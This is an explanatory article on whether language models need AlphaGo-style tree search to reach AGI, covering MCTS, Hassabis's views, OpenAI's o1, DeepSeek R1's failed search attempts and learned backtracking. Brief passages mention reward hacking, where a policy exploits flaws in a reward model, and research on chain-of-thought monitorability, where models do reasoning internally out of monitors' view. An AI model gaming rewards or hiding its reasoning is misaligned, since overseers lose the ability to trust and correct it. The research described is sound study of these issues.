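# Do language models need AlphaGo-style search and planning to reach AGI?

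## What did Hassabis propose, and what did OpenAI do instead?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. It writes by adding each prediction to the text and then predicting again. Developers first train it on a very large amount of existing text, which produces the base model. Most then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a program or a person scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A model can also write out intermediate steps before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This helps with an integral or a proof for much the same reason that pencil and paper help a person.

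Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory that is now Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes a demanding test he has proposed, which is to train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Other researchers define AGI more by the share of paid work a system can do, so a method could well be enough to reach AGI under one definition but not the other.

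In February 2024 Hassabis argued that language models would probably not reach AGI on their own, and that they would need a planning search on top, like the one his laboratory had built for the board game Go. Seven months later OpenAI released o1, which reasoned much better than earlier models in mathematics and programming and, as far as outsiders can tell, ran no such search when it answered. The disagreement is hard to understand without knowing what the search does.

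### How AlphaZero searches

DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in March 2016. It had learned partly from games played by human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without them. AlphaZero then extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), starting from random play and given only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), which Hassabis co-authored, describes how AlphaZero works.

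A single network takes in a position and outputs a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each legal move, and the value is one number that estimates how the game will end. AlphaGo had used a separate network for each, which is why people still speak of a policy model and a value model.

The program looks ahead by Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) rather than just playing the move with the highest probability. MCTS is an explicit search, in which a program outside the network generates options, scores them and decides which to pursue. The tree starts from the current position and grows over many simulations. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) lists the four numbers the program stores for every branch: the visit count, the total value, the mean value Q and the prior probability P that the policy gave the move.

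Each simulation begins with selection. Starting from the root, the program follows the branch with the highest score at every node, where

score = Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits)

"Visits" is the number of times the search has gone down that branch, "total visits" is the sum over all the branches at the node, and c sets the weight given to exploration. (According to *AlphaViT* (2024), c rises slowly during the search in the original AlphaZero, but stays constant in the later game-playing program the paper describes.) The first term favours branches that have turned out well. The second is large for moves with a high prior and shrinks as visits accumulate, so the search eventually tries neglected branches.

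Selection ends at a position the program has not yet examined. The program expands the tree there and evaluates the position by running the network once, which yields priors for the new branches and a value for the position. According to *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of such systems, standard MCTS treats expansion and evaluation as separate phases, while AlphaZero interweaves them. AlphaGo evaluated positions partly by playing quick games out to the end, whereas AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero rely on the network's estimate. In the last step, backing-up, the program carries the new value back along the path to the root, adding one to each visit count and recomputing each mean.

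The rule also applies outside board games. In a mathematics problem, the position could be a half-finished solution, a move could be the next reasoning step, and the value could be the estimated chance that the solution comes out right. Suppose the search has three candidate steps and has made 16 visits, so the square root of the visit count is 4, and c is 1.5.

| Candidate step | Prior P | Visits | Value Q | Exploration term | Score |
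|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 4 / 11 = 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Second | 0.3 | 4 | 0.6 | 1.5 × 0.3 × 4 / 5 = 0.36 | 0.96 |
| Third | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 4 / 3 = 0.20 | 0.40 |

The policy gives the first step the highest probability, but the search selects the second, which has a higher mean evaluation so far and fewer visits. Suppose this visit returns a low evaluation of 0.2. Backing up that value lowers the second step's mean from 0.60 to 0.52, and with 5 visits out of 17 its score drops to 0.83. The first step's score has meanwhile risen slightly to 0.84, so the next simulation goes there.

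When the simulations run out, the program uses the visit counts to choose its move and saves them as training data. If the three values in the table had held steady, 200 visits would have split into roughly 81, 115 and 4, or 40, 58 and 2 percent, compared with the policy's initial 60, 30 and 10 percent. Training moves the policy towards the search's percentages and the value estimate v towards the actual result z, which the program learns only at the end of the game. It does this by minimising (z − v)² − Σ π log p, plus a small penalty on large network weights, where π is the search's percentages and p is the policy's. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which find better moves and so improve the network again.

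Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, measured how much search adds once training is over. AlphaGo Zero's network reached an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move with no lookahead, and 5,185 with search. On this scale, a 200-point gap means that the stronger side wins three games in four. The network alone was slightly weaker than the early AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015 (3,144), while the full program was far stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol (3,739). If anything, the comparison understates what search contributed, because the network had learned its moves from search.

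### Hassabis's argument in 2024

In the podcast episode *Demis Hassabis*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether AlphaGo-style tree search could be added on top of language models. Hassabis called it a very promising direction. He said large models had to keep getting better at predicting the world, and described them as "a necessary, but probably insufficient component of an AGI system". DeepMind was working on adding planning mechanisms like AlphaZero's, which would use the model to make concrete plans towards a goal. Patel later asked about reaching AGI through reinforcement learning alone, with no human data. Hassabis thought this was possible in theory, but saw no sense in throwing away the knowledge already on the web. He bet that the final system would include large multimodal models, but that they probably wouldn't be enough and "you'll need this additional planning search on top."

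Hassabis qualified his claim with "probably" and said in the same interview that how far scaling alone would go was an empirical question. He also had more in mind than MCTS. For example, he imagined chaining lines of reasoning together and using search to explore large spaces of possibility. A model that tried several lines of reasoning within its own chain of thought would already meet part of that description, which makes it harder to say whether o1 is evidence against his claim.

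Patel objected that AlphaGo had to run its network at every node of the tree, which would take a great deal of compute with a language model. Hassabis answered that the better the world model, the less search it needs. He estimated that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, or the chess program Stockfish would look at perhaps millions of possible moves for each decision, AlphaZero at tens of thousands of positions, and a human grandmaster at a few hundred. These figures are rough. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. At a minute a move, as in their match, AlphaZero would search nearly five million positions and Stockfish about four billion. Stockfish therefore searched almost 900 times as many positions, yet AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games. Hassabis was still using the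 comparison in 2026, in a conversation at Stanford published by McDowell (2026). He said that Kasparov's brain had impressed him more than Deep Blue had, and that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, also used a learned guide to narrow an enormous search.

This reply better supports the claim that search can be practical than the claim that it is necessary. If better models need less search, a good enough model might need hardly any, at least from an outside program. Hassabis came close to granting this when he discussed Einstein. "Our brains are not built for doing Monte Carlo tree search," he said, but Einstein made up for that with an extremely accurate mental model of physics, which could take him to a promising place where a little search was enough. Hassabis also called the brain the "existence proof" that general intelligence is possible. Together, these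 remarks imply that general intelligence as such does not require MCTS. They support the weaker view that a machine with a poorer model of the world than Einstein's can make up some of the difference by searching more.

Hassabis acknowledged a second difficulty. A game has a clear winner, but most real-world problems have no such score, and without one the value model has nothing reliable to learn from. He thought that people could usually specify the goal for scientific problems, at least.

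### From Q* to o1

For most of the following year, many outsiders assumed that OpenAI was building something similar. News of a project called Q* had leaked in November 2023, during the company's leadership crisis. According to the leak, as quoted in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* (2024), the new model could solve certain mathematical problems when given vast computing resources. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter and worked on post-training (everything after the base model) at the Allen Institute for AI, guessed that Q* searched over a tree of reasoning steps to produce good solutions to train on. This was a natural guess because OpenAI had also hired Noam Brown, whose earlier poker programs had reached superhuman strength by searching during play.

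When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it said that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more test-time compute, the computation spent on answering a question. OpenAI hid the full chains of thought from users and published only a handful of examples.

Lambert concluded that o1 was searching as it answered. From OpenAI's chart of accuracy against test-time compute, it looked to him as if the company could adjust how much compute the model used, and widening a search would be one way to do so. OpenAI also charged $60 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), which he thought was a lot for a model probably no bigger than its predecessor, GPT-4o. The price might cover generating several candidate steps at a time, which a process reward model, a model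 that scores each step of a solution, would then rank. The sample chains of thought also backtracked midway, whereas language models at the time tended to stick with an error once they had made it. Lambert reported that an OpenAI representative had told developers o1 was a "model" and "not a system", but he thought this might not be the whole story.

Later that autumn Rush and Ritter, in *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, sorted the guesses about OpenAI's method into four "suspects". OpenAI might have sampled many chains of thought and trained on those that reached a correct answer, guided the sampling with a process reward model, run an AlphaZero-style search during training, or trained on chains that begin with a mistake and recover from it. Rush and Ritter's points in favour of the AlphaZero suspect were that AlphaZero was a major success of reinforcement learning and that the method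 can use more computation in training. Their points against it were the resources needed to keep many half-finished solutions open, the complexity of the algorithm, and OpenAI's own comments.

Lambert changed his mind in December, and Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) argues the case he had rejected in September. He now thought the chart could be made without a setting that controls how much compute the model uses. Sampling the model many times on each problem, grouping the answers by how much compute each happened to use, and scoring each group can produce a curve of accuracy against compute without any search. He also thought branching suited text badly, because it wasn't clear to him how a language model could reliably produce one reasoning step at a time while a program branched off and checked each. His team had some evidence from its own work with reinforcement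 learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on its own attempts and rewards it when a checker accepts the final answer. When they let a run go on for longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain of thought. Lambert answered "No" to Rush's question about whether OpenAI used MCTS in training.

In both posts, Lambert is inferring from public material. The second is more persuasive, mainly because it explains the same clues with a simpler method. But in it he still guesses that OpenAI used other language models to find and correct the errors in failed chains. A reader of the December post pointed out that a company could search over many candidates during training, rewrite the results as single chains that start badly and then change course, and teach the model to produce such chains unaided. A model that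 produces a single chain of thought when it answers could therefore still have been trained with search.

### What OpenAI's researchers have said

OpenAI never published o1's full recipe, but members of the team described the approach soon after the release in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Akkaya said they had trained the o1 models with reinforcement learning "to be able to think". Brown, like Hassabis, began with AlphaGo, which took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than the top human players without that time. But he said that MCTS, which worked well for Go, did not work for poker, so each domain needed its own method even where the neural networks were general. He valued o1's way of thinking for longer because it worked on many kinds of problem. Lightman attributed this to the use of text, since almost any problem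 can be expressed in it and OpenAI now had a way to do reinforcement learning on that general interface.

Brown said that longer thinking helps when a correct solution is hard to find and easy to recognise, as with a Sudoku puzzle. It doesn't help someone recall a forgotten fact, such as the capital of Bhutan.

The team had wanted a model that could notice its mistakes and try another approach, and had discussed at length how to build one. According to Brown, they tried simply having the model think for longer, at first as a baseline, and the abilities appeared "almost emergently". Lightman had worked mostly on mathematics at OpenAI, including on several purpose-built systems. He recalled that a model trained by the new method outscored all of them, and that its chains of thought showed it getting stuck, stepping back and looking for a better path. He had not expected that from a model that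 only predicts the next token. This behavior is learned search, in which the model tries, checks and abandons approaches within a single chain of thought, without an outside program.

These recollections come from people with a product to present. The three did not explain how OpenAI scored the attempts, or whether any tree search had helped to make training data. Outsiders still have to infer both. Some evidence has come from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 published its method for a comparable reasoning model, R1, and reported that its own attempt at MCTS had failed.

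Brown later stated the aim more plainly in the slides for his 2026 Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs*. He showed the gap between AlphaGo Zero with and without search, then asked whether language models have any general way to scale the computation they spend on an answer. An older method was to sample many solutions and take the most common one. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this raised the score of Google's Minerva model from 33.6 to 50.3 percent, but the gains ran out before 100 samples. Trained chains of thought scaled further. OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. For work lasting days or weeks, Brown turned to scaffolds, programs that organise a model's work from outside. He also suggested running several agents side by side, because a chain of thought is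 serial and the waiting time eventually becomes the bottleneck. OpenAI did without AlphaGo's algorithm but has brought back outside structure for the longest tasks.

### Hassabis's view in 2026

Hassabis still favoured AlphaGo-style search and planning after reasoning models appeared. In March 2026, ten years after the match in Seoul, he wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) that combining the world models of Gemini (Google's large model) with AlphaGo's search and planning techniques and the use of specialised AI tools would "prove to be critical for AGI". He added that the latest Gemini models already used some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He does not specify which ones in the essay, and he counts a wide range of systems as descendants of AlphaGo, including AlphaProof, which searches for formal proofs, and a system in which agents debate scientific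 hypotheses.

A month later, in Y Combinator's *Demis Hassabis* (2026), an interview at the start-up accelerator, he described the thinking modes and chain-of-thought reasoning of all the leading models as aspects of AlphaGo's work coming back. He said DeepMind was also revisiting its older ideas, including MCTS, at today's scale and in a more general form, and he expected many of the next few years' advances to come from there. Asked what was fundamentally missing, he listed continual learning (continuing to learn after training ends), long-term reasoning, some aspects of memory, and more consistent performance, but not tree search. He was less certain than a month earlier about what remained to be done. He thought incremental improvements to existing techniques might be enough, but put the odds that one or two big ideas were still missing at about 50-50.

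This is a softer position than the one he took in the 2024 interview, when he bet that large models would need planning search. By April 2026 he counted the chain of thought as part of that same tradition, and thought there was about an even chance that no further big idea was needed. His prediction largely came true if trained reasoning counts as another form of AlphaGo's approach. But if he meant a separate search program running on top of the model, o1 is evidence that much progress was possible without one.

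On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). In April, Hassabis expected AGI around 2030. In October, he expected it in two to three years, which points to 2028 or 2029, according to Kanchwala's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* profile.

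## What happens when tree search is added to a language model?

Researchers were putting search programs around language models more than a year before o1. One early test was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, 13 − 9 leaves 4, 4 and 10, then 10 − 4 leaves 4 and 6, and 4 × 6 is 24. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) treated each of the three equations as a step in a tree. At every step, GPT-4 proposed several possible equations and rated each one three times on whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24 ("sure", "maybe" or "impossible"). A program then kept the five best candidates.

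On 100 fairly hard games, GPT-4 solved 4% with a single chain of thought and 74% with tree search. Taking the most common answer from 100 chains solved 9%. Even when Yao and colleagues counted a game as solved if any of the 100 chains was right, the figure was only 49%. About 60% of the chains went wrong in the first equation.

Over half of the improvement came without keeping several branches open. The program already scored 45% when it kept only the best candidate at each step, so proposing options and rating them before committing helped a great deal. The game also suits tree search because the steps are obvious and a model can often recognize that the remaining numbers are too small. Even so, the search took a lot of computation. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates about 70 positions per game and four model calls per position,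 or some 280 calls for one small puzzle.

### Search as a source of training data

AlphaZero used its searches to train its network, and several groups tried the same with language models. The simplest way to train a model on its own solutions is to keep those with the right final answer, but some of these get there by faulty steps. Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024), in *ReST-MCTS*, used a search tree to tell the steps apart. They counted a step as correct if some path through it reached the known answer. Each partial solution has a value v, which starts at 0. A correct step raises it, and a wrong one lowers it (though never below 0), by

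(1 − v) / (m + 1)

where m is the number of steps still needed. In a three-step solution, correct steps take the value to 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the second step is wrong, the solution is no closer to the answer, so m stays at 2 and the value falls from 1/3 to 1/9. A process reward model learned to predict these values, the policy learned from the paths that ended correctly, and the improved pair then searched again. With the same search budget, the method beat both voting and picking the highest-scoring of several complete answers.

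That advantage has not carried over reliably to newer models. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-MCTS*, tested the method on GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-30B. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 20% with both models, while plain prompting scored 49% and 53% respectively. It did beat plain prompting on difficult science questions. Cheng and colleagues were promoting their own search method, which shares information between branches and scored 53% and 63% on the AIME, so their results for a rival method deserve some caution. Still, a drop this large in both models is hard to attribute to chance.

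Guan and colleagues had more success with rStar-Math, which checked each reasoning step by running Python code written with it. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a model with 7 billion parameters reached 90.0% on the MATH benchmark and 53.3% on the AIME after four rounds of search and training. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, reports 92.8% and 55.5% for a model of the same size that used no tree search. That model had learned from solutions written by the much larger R1, so the results show that both approaches can work, but not which is better.

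### DeepSeek's failed attempts

DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and process reward models early in its work on R1. For MCTS, it prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, which gave the search places to branch. A pre-trained value model guided the search for answers to questions. DeepSeek then trained the policy and the value model on the results, and planned to repeat the cycle until both were much stronger.

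The cycle stalled, partly because text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game, which has a fairly well-defined set of moves. The possibilities multiply with every token, so DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node. The model then tended to get stuck in local optima, meaning solutions that are better than nearby alternatives but worse than the best ones elsewhere. DeepSeek also found it inherently difficult to train a value model that could judge small steps well. The value model guides every step of the search, so poor estimates lead to poor answers.

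DeepSeek-AI gives a further reason when explaining its choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. A value model has to predict from a partial answer whether the final answer will be right. But a reasoning model often writes something wrong and later corrects it, so an error partway through is weak evidence that the final answer will be wrong. A Go player can't take back a bad move. If DeepSeek-AI is right, a model that gets better at correcting itself also becomes harder for an outside program to steer, because scores of its partial answers predict the final result less well.

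DeepSeek had three objections to process reward models:

- It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
- The policy learns to exploit flaws in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking. Retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

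It still found these models good at ranking finished answers and useful for guiding a search, but the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation during large-scale reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek wrote that its failures did not mean the methods were incapable of producing good reasoning models. It said Monte Carlo tree search could improve answers at test time when paired with a pre-trained value model, but DeepSeek could not reproduce AlphaZero's loop of search and training. It described these attempts without giving scores or compute budgets, so outsiders can't tell how close they came to working.

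### Attempts at repair

A checker can replace the value model. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) adds MCTS to RLVR, which normally samples several separate attempts at each problem. It builds a tree of attempts, checks the final answers and passes the results back to the steps that led to them, giving later steps more credit. If every attempt fails, the model learns from the one in which it was most confident. To save computation, *DeepSearch* concentrates on problems that the model solves less than a quarter of the time.

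Wu and colleagues added tree search to the training of a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already been through 3,000 steps of RLVR. The finished model doesn't need the tree when it answers. Fifty more steps with the tree took 330 GPU hours and raised the model's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 61.70% to 62.95%. Ordinary training reached 61.78% with about the same computation, and 62.02% with almost six times as much. But a basic version of their MCTS lowered the score to 60.27%, so the gain depended on changes to the algorithm, such as comparing all the open branches at once instead of working down from the root each time.

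Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, identified a problem with the visit count that MCTS uses to favour neglected branches. The same idea can be worded in many ways, and ordinary MCTS treats each wording as new. In one of their examples, two branches make the same substitution and reach the same quadratic equation, while a third takes a different approach. After eight visits to the first branch and one to each of the others, ordinary MCTS treats the second and third as equally unexplored, even though the second repeats the first. They prove for a simplified case that if every inferior idea comes in m wordings, the search eventually loses about m times as much by trying them.

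Their remedy estimates how familiar an idea is from the model's internal representation of it. Each time the search reaches a representation, a small network is trained to predict a new random string of +1s and −1s from it. After n visits, the best prediction for each position in the string is the average of n random signs, whose square is 1/n on average. An output near zero therefore indicates a familiar idea. Similar ideas tend to have similar representations, so visits to one wording of an idea also count to some extent towards its other wordings.

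| Study and model | No tree search | Basic MCTS | Modified MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 1.5B model, search in training only | 61.70 | 60.27 | 62.95 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, search in training and at test time | 21.63 | 27.83 | 32.79 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B, search in training and at test time | 51.96 | 62.13 | 66.50 |

The scores are average percentages on mathematics benchmarks, and the two studies used different sets of benchmarks. The larger gains in the lower rows come mostly from searching at test time. Standard MCTS raised the two models to 27.54% and 59.67% even after ordinary reinforcement learning, and using it in training as well added little. Some of the gain may come from voting rather than the tree, because the search rewards branches whose answers agree with the majority. Before reinforcement learning, search lowered Qwen3-4B's score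 from 30.46% to 27.38%.

Search programs also differ in how well they use a budget. In *Beyond Fixed Budgets*, Mahila, Maurya and colleagues (2026) compared two Tree of Thoughts methods on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. With 3,000 tokens per problem, the MCTS method failed to finish a solution to as many as 74% of the problems in Math500, a set of 500 competition problems. Raising the budget to 10,000 tokens increased the smaller model's accuracy from 23.4% to 45.5%. The other method merges branches that look alike and permanently discards the duplicates. It found first answers sooner, but it used only about 2,000 tokens whatever its budget, because it ran out of branches. With the smaller model, it ran out on 1,308 of 1,319 simpler arithmetic problems. The remedy of Zhang and colleagues seems less likely to run out, because it makes similar branches less attractive without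 deleting them.

### Many attempts or one long one

A developer can also use more test-time compute without a tree, by voting over many separate answers. DeepSeek-AI compared this with R1's trained reasoning on the 2024 AIME. Voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score from 9.3% to 13.4%, while R1 scored 79.8% with a single answer. On a larger set of 2024 competition problems, GPT-4o solved 24.7% using an average of 711 tokens, and R1 solved 61.8% using 8,793. Sixteen GPT-4o answers therefore use more tokens than one R1 answer, but voting over sixteen barely improved GPT-4o's score.

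Voting can't make up for a model usually getting a problem wrong, because a wrong answer often wins the vote. The comparison is weaker evidence on whether long chains beat parallel samples in general, since R1 and GPT-4o are different models with different training. Even DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but isn't a reasoning model, scored 39.2% on the same AIME.

Voting raised R1's own score from 79.8% to 86.7%. Its pass@64, the share of problems for which at least one of 64 answers was right, was 90.0%. On the roughly 3% of problems that make up the difference, R1 had produced the right answer but it lost the vote, and a perfect checker would have picked it. DeepSeek therefore regards voting and MCTS as possible complements to long reasoning.

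Fairer comparisons keep the model the same. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 and models distilled from R1 answer each question several times, either independently or with earlier answers in view. Independent answers did better in both mathematics and programming. The way the final answer was chosen did not explain the gap, which remained when both methods chose in the same way. Nor did the longer prompt, since adding up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code did not hurt performance. The main cause seemed to be a lack of exploration. With an earlier answer in view, the models thought for less time and sometimes repeated that answer word for word.

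This comparison matched the number of answers rather than tokens, and answering again is different from writing one longer chain. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) fixed the budget at 16,000 tokens and found that, in small models with at most 8 billion parameters, parallel thinking was about 22% more accurate than repeatedly telling the model to wait and think more. By contrast, *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi-K2 did better at equal compute when each attempt refined the last than when attempts ran in parallel.

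The kind of task probably explains some of the disagreement. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma3 on long sequences of simple operations, where an early mistake makes everything after it wrong. Voting across separate attempts gave only a marginal gain, far smaller than the gain from a chain of thought with the same number of tokens. Separate attempts are more useful when a problem allows several approaches and the model may start with the wrong one.

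Parallel attempts also shorten the wait that Brown saw as a bottleneck, since 64 chains can run at once. But separate chains repeat much of the same work and can't build on each other's results.

### Strong systems that still search from outside

AlphaProof is the mathematics system closest to AlphaZero. It combines language models with AlphaZero's reinforcement learning and tree search, and it writes proofs in a formal language, so that a program can check every step. Together with a geometry system, it reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard with proofs in ordinary language. Hassabis writes that Gemini's Deep Think mode did so with "an approach inspired by AlphaGo", which might mean tree search, parallel samples or just reinforcement learning. Brown, in his account of OpenAI's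 model, also doesn't say whether it used tree search.

AlphaEvolve, DeepMind's coding agent, uses evolutionary search instead of MCTS. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the better ones become the starting points for more changes. According to Hassabis, AlphaEvolve found a new way to multiply matrices, an operation that nearly all modern neural networks depend on.

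The largest structures outside the model in 2026 are teams of agents. About 10,000 agents spent 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). A computer checked the finished proof. The agents searched in the broad sense that many explored at once, but the figures don't show how they divided the work or whether any program built a tree.

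A reliable checker matters more as the search gets bigger. Suppose one candidate proof in a thousand is correct, and a checker accepts every correct proof but also one in a hundred of the wrong ones. From 100,000 candidates, it would accept 100 correct proofs and about 1,000 wrong ones. Generating more candidates would not improve that ratio. A checker that never accepts a wrong proof leaves only correct ones, however many candidates it checks. In their survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that tree search works best when something can reliably verify the final result, such as a numerical answer or a program with tests. In those areas, they write, MCTS methods often gain 10 to 40% over letting the model write its most likely answer. Many other tasks have no such check. DeepSeek-AI found that using a language model to grade answers worked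 well for short, definite ones but poorly for long-form writing, where correctness is more a matter of judgement.

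## Does reinforcement learning teach a model to search within its own reasoning?

DeepSeek's successful method was much simpler than the tree search it gave up on. The clearest example is R1-Zero, an experimental model DeepSeek made before R1 by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Developers usually train a model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that step because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

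### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

For each question, the model writes 16 separate answers, each with a chain of thought followed by a final result. A program checks the result against the known solution or, for code, runs tests. The model also earns reward for putting the two parts between the right tags, but nothing for what the reasoning contains, as DeepSeek-AI explains in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), measures how far answer i is above or below average by its advantage,

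A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

where r_i is the reward for that answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question.

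GRPO applies the advantage to the whole answer, so when a chain of thought goes wrong, recovers and ends correctly, training reinforces the recovery along with everything else. This can strengthen backtracking even though no one rewards it directly. GRPO also doesn't use a value model, which had held back DeepSeek's tree search.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and about 5.3 million answers in total. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers steadily lengthened to thousands of tokens. According to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, accuracy on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark rose from about 55% to 90%, while the easier levels reached 90 to 95% early on. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent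 at first and became common only after step 8,000. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and both accuracy and length jumped, so the extra room may explain part of the late rise in "wait".

These habits could have come from the training data of R1-Zero's base model. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that this data contained a lot of written reasoning, including web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models.

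### Where the backtracking comes from

A language model can learn to search in text if its training data includes searches. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues showed this in *Stream of Search (SoS)* (2024) with Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 except that the target number varies. They had simple search programs work on 500,000 problems and write down everything they tried, including dead ends. In one example, the goal is to make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44. The written search tries more than two dozen other equations before it returns to 74 − 44 = 30 and 36 − 24 = 12, whose difference is 18.

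Gandhi and colleagues trained one model with 250 million parameters on these records and another on clean solutions only. The first solved 51.27% of new problems and the second 25.73%, even though only 57% of the records ended in a solution. After further training that rewarded correct answers, the first kind of model solved about 36% of a set of problems on which the search programs had failed when making the data. A different one of the 12 search strategies might have solved many of those problems, so a second set that none of the 12 could solve is a better test. The model solved about 4% of that set. It had therefore learned to search within a single text and could sometimes solve problems that the programs it learned from could not, though it was a tiny model trained on only one game.

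Larger base models pick up some of these habits from ordinary text, and how much reinforcement learning helps depends on which habits they have. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, 2025) used the same reinforcement learning to train two base models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on Countdown. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B reached 30%. Before training, Qwen checked its results, abandoned failing approaches, set subgoals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did.

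They then showed Llama example solutions containing these habits before repeating the training, and it caught up with Qwen. It did equally well when every example ended in a wrong answer, so the habits mattered more than whether the answers were correct. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30 to 35%. Reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and checking, while the other two habits faded when all four had been taught together. This is good evidence that backtracking and checking help a model learn, and that reinforcement learning builds on what the base model already does.

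### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A model might write "wait, let me check" without the check affecting its answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested how much the text matters in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) by cutting chains of thought short at successive points and making the model answer immediately. If the model's eventual answer is as likely after the first few words as after the full chain, the rest of the chain contributed little.

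They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks. The chain's importance fell on 19 tasks, and its importance score ended close to zero on 18 of the 40, which suggests that the model had effectively settled on an answer before it wrote any reasoning. On the tasks where the chain mattered least, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The chain reliably became more important only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Its importance grew on Countdown, which fits the results of Gandhi and colleagues. But cutting a chain short removes everything after the cut, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of backtracking.

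Even when a chain of reasoning matters, it may not be sound. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports that correct answers to grade-school math problems often come with invalid written reasoning, especially on the harder ones.

Some of the work therefore happens inside the network, and better base models seem to do more of it there. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes to the network's architecture also let it do more of the work internally. An ordinary network passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before it has to produce text. A looped network can take more steps because it reuses its layers. OpenAI's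 GPT-6 Astra reportedly has this design (draganover, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, 2026).

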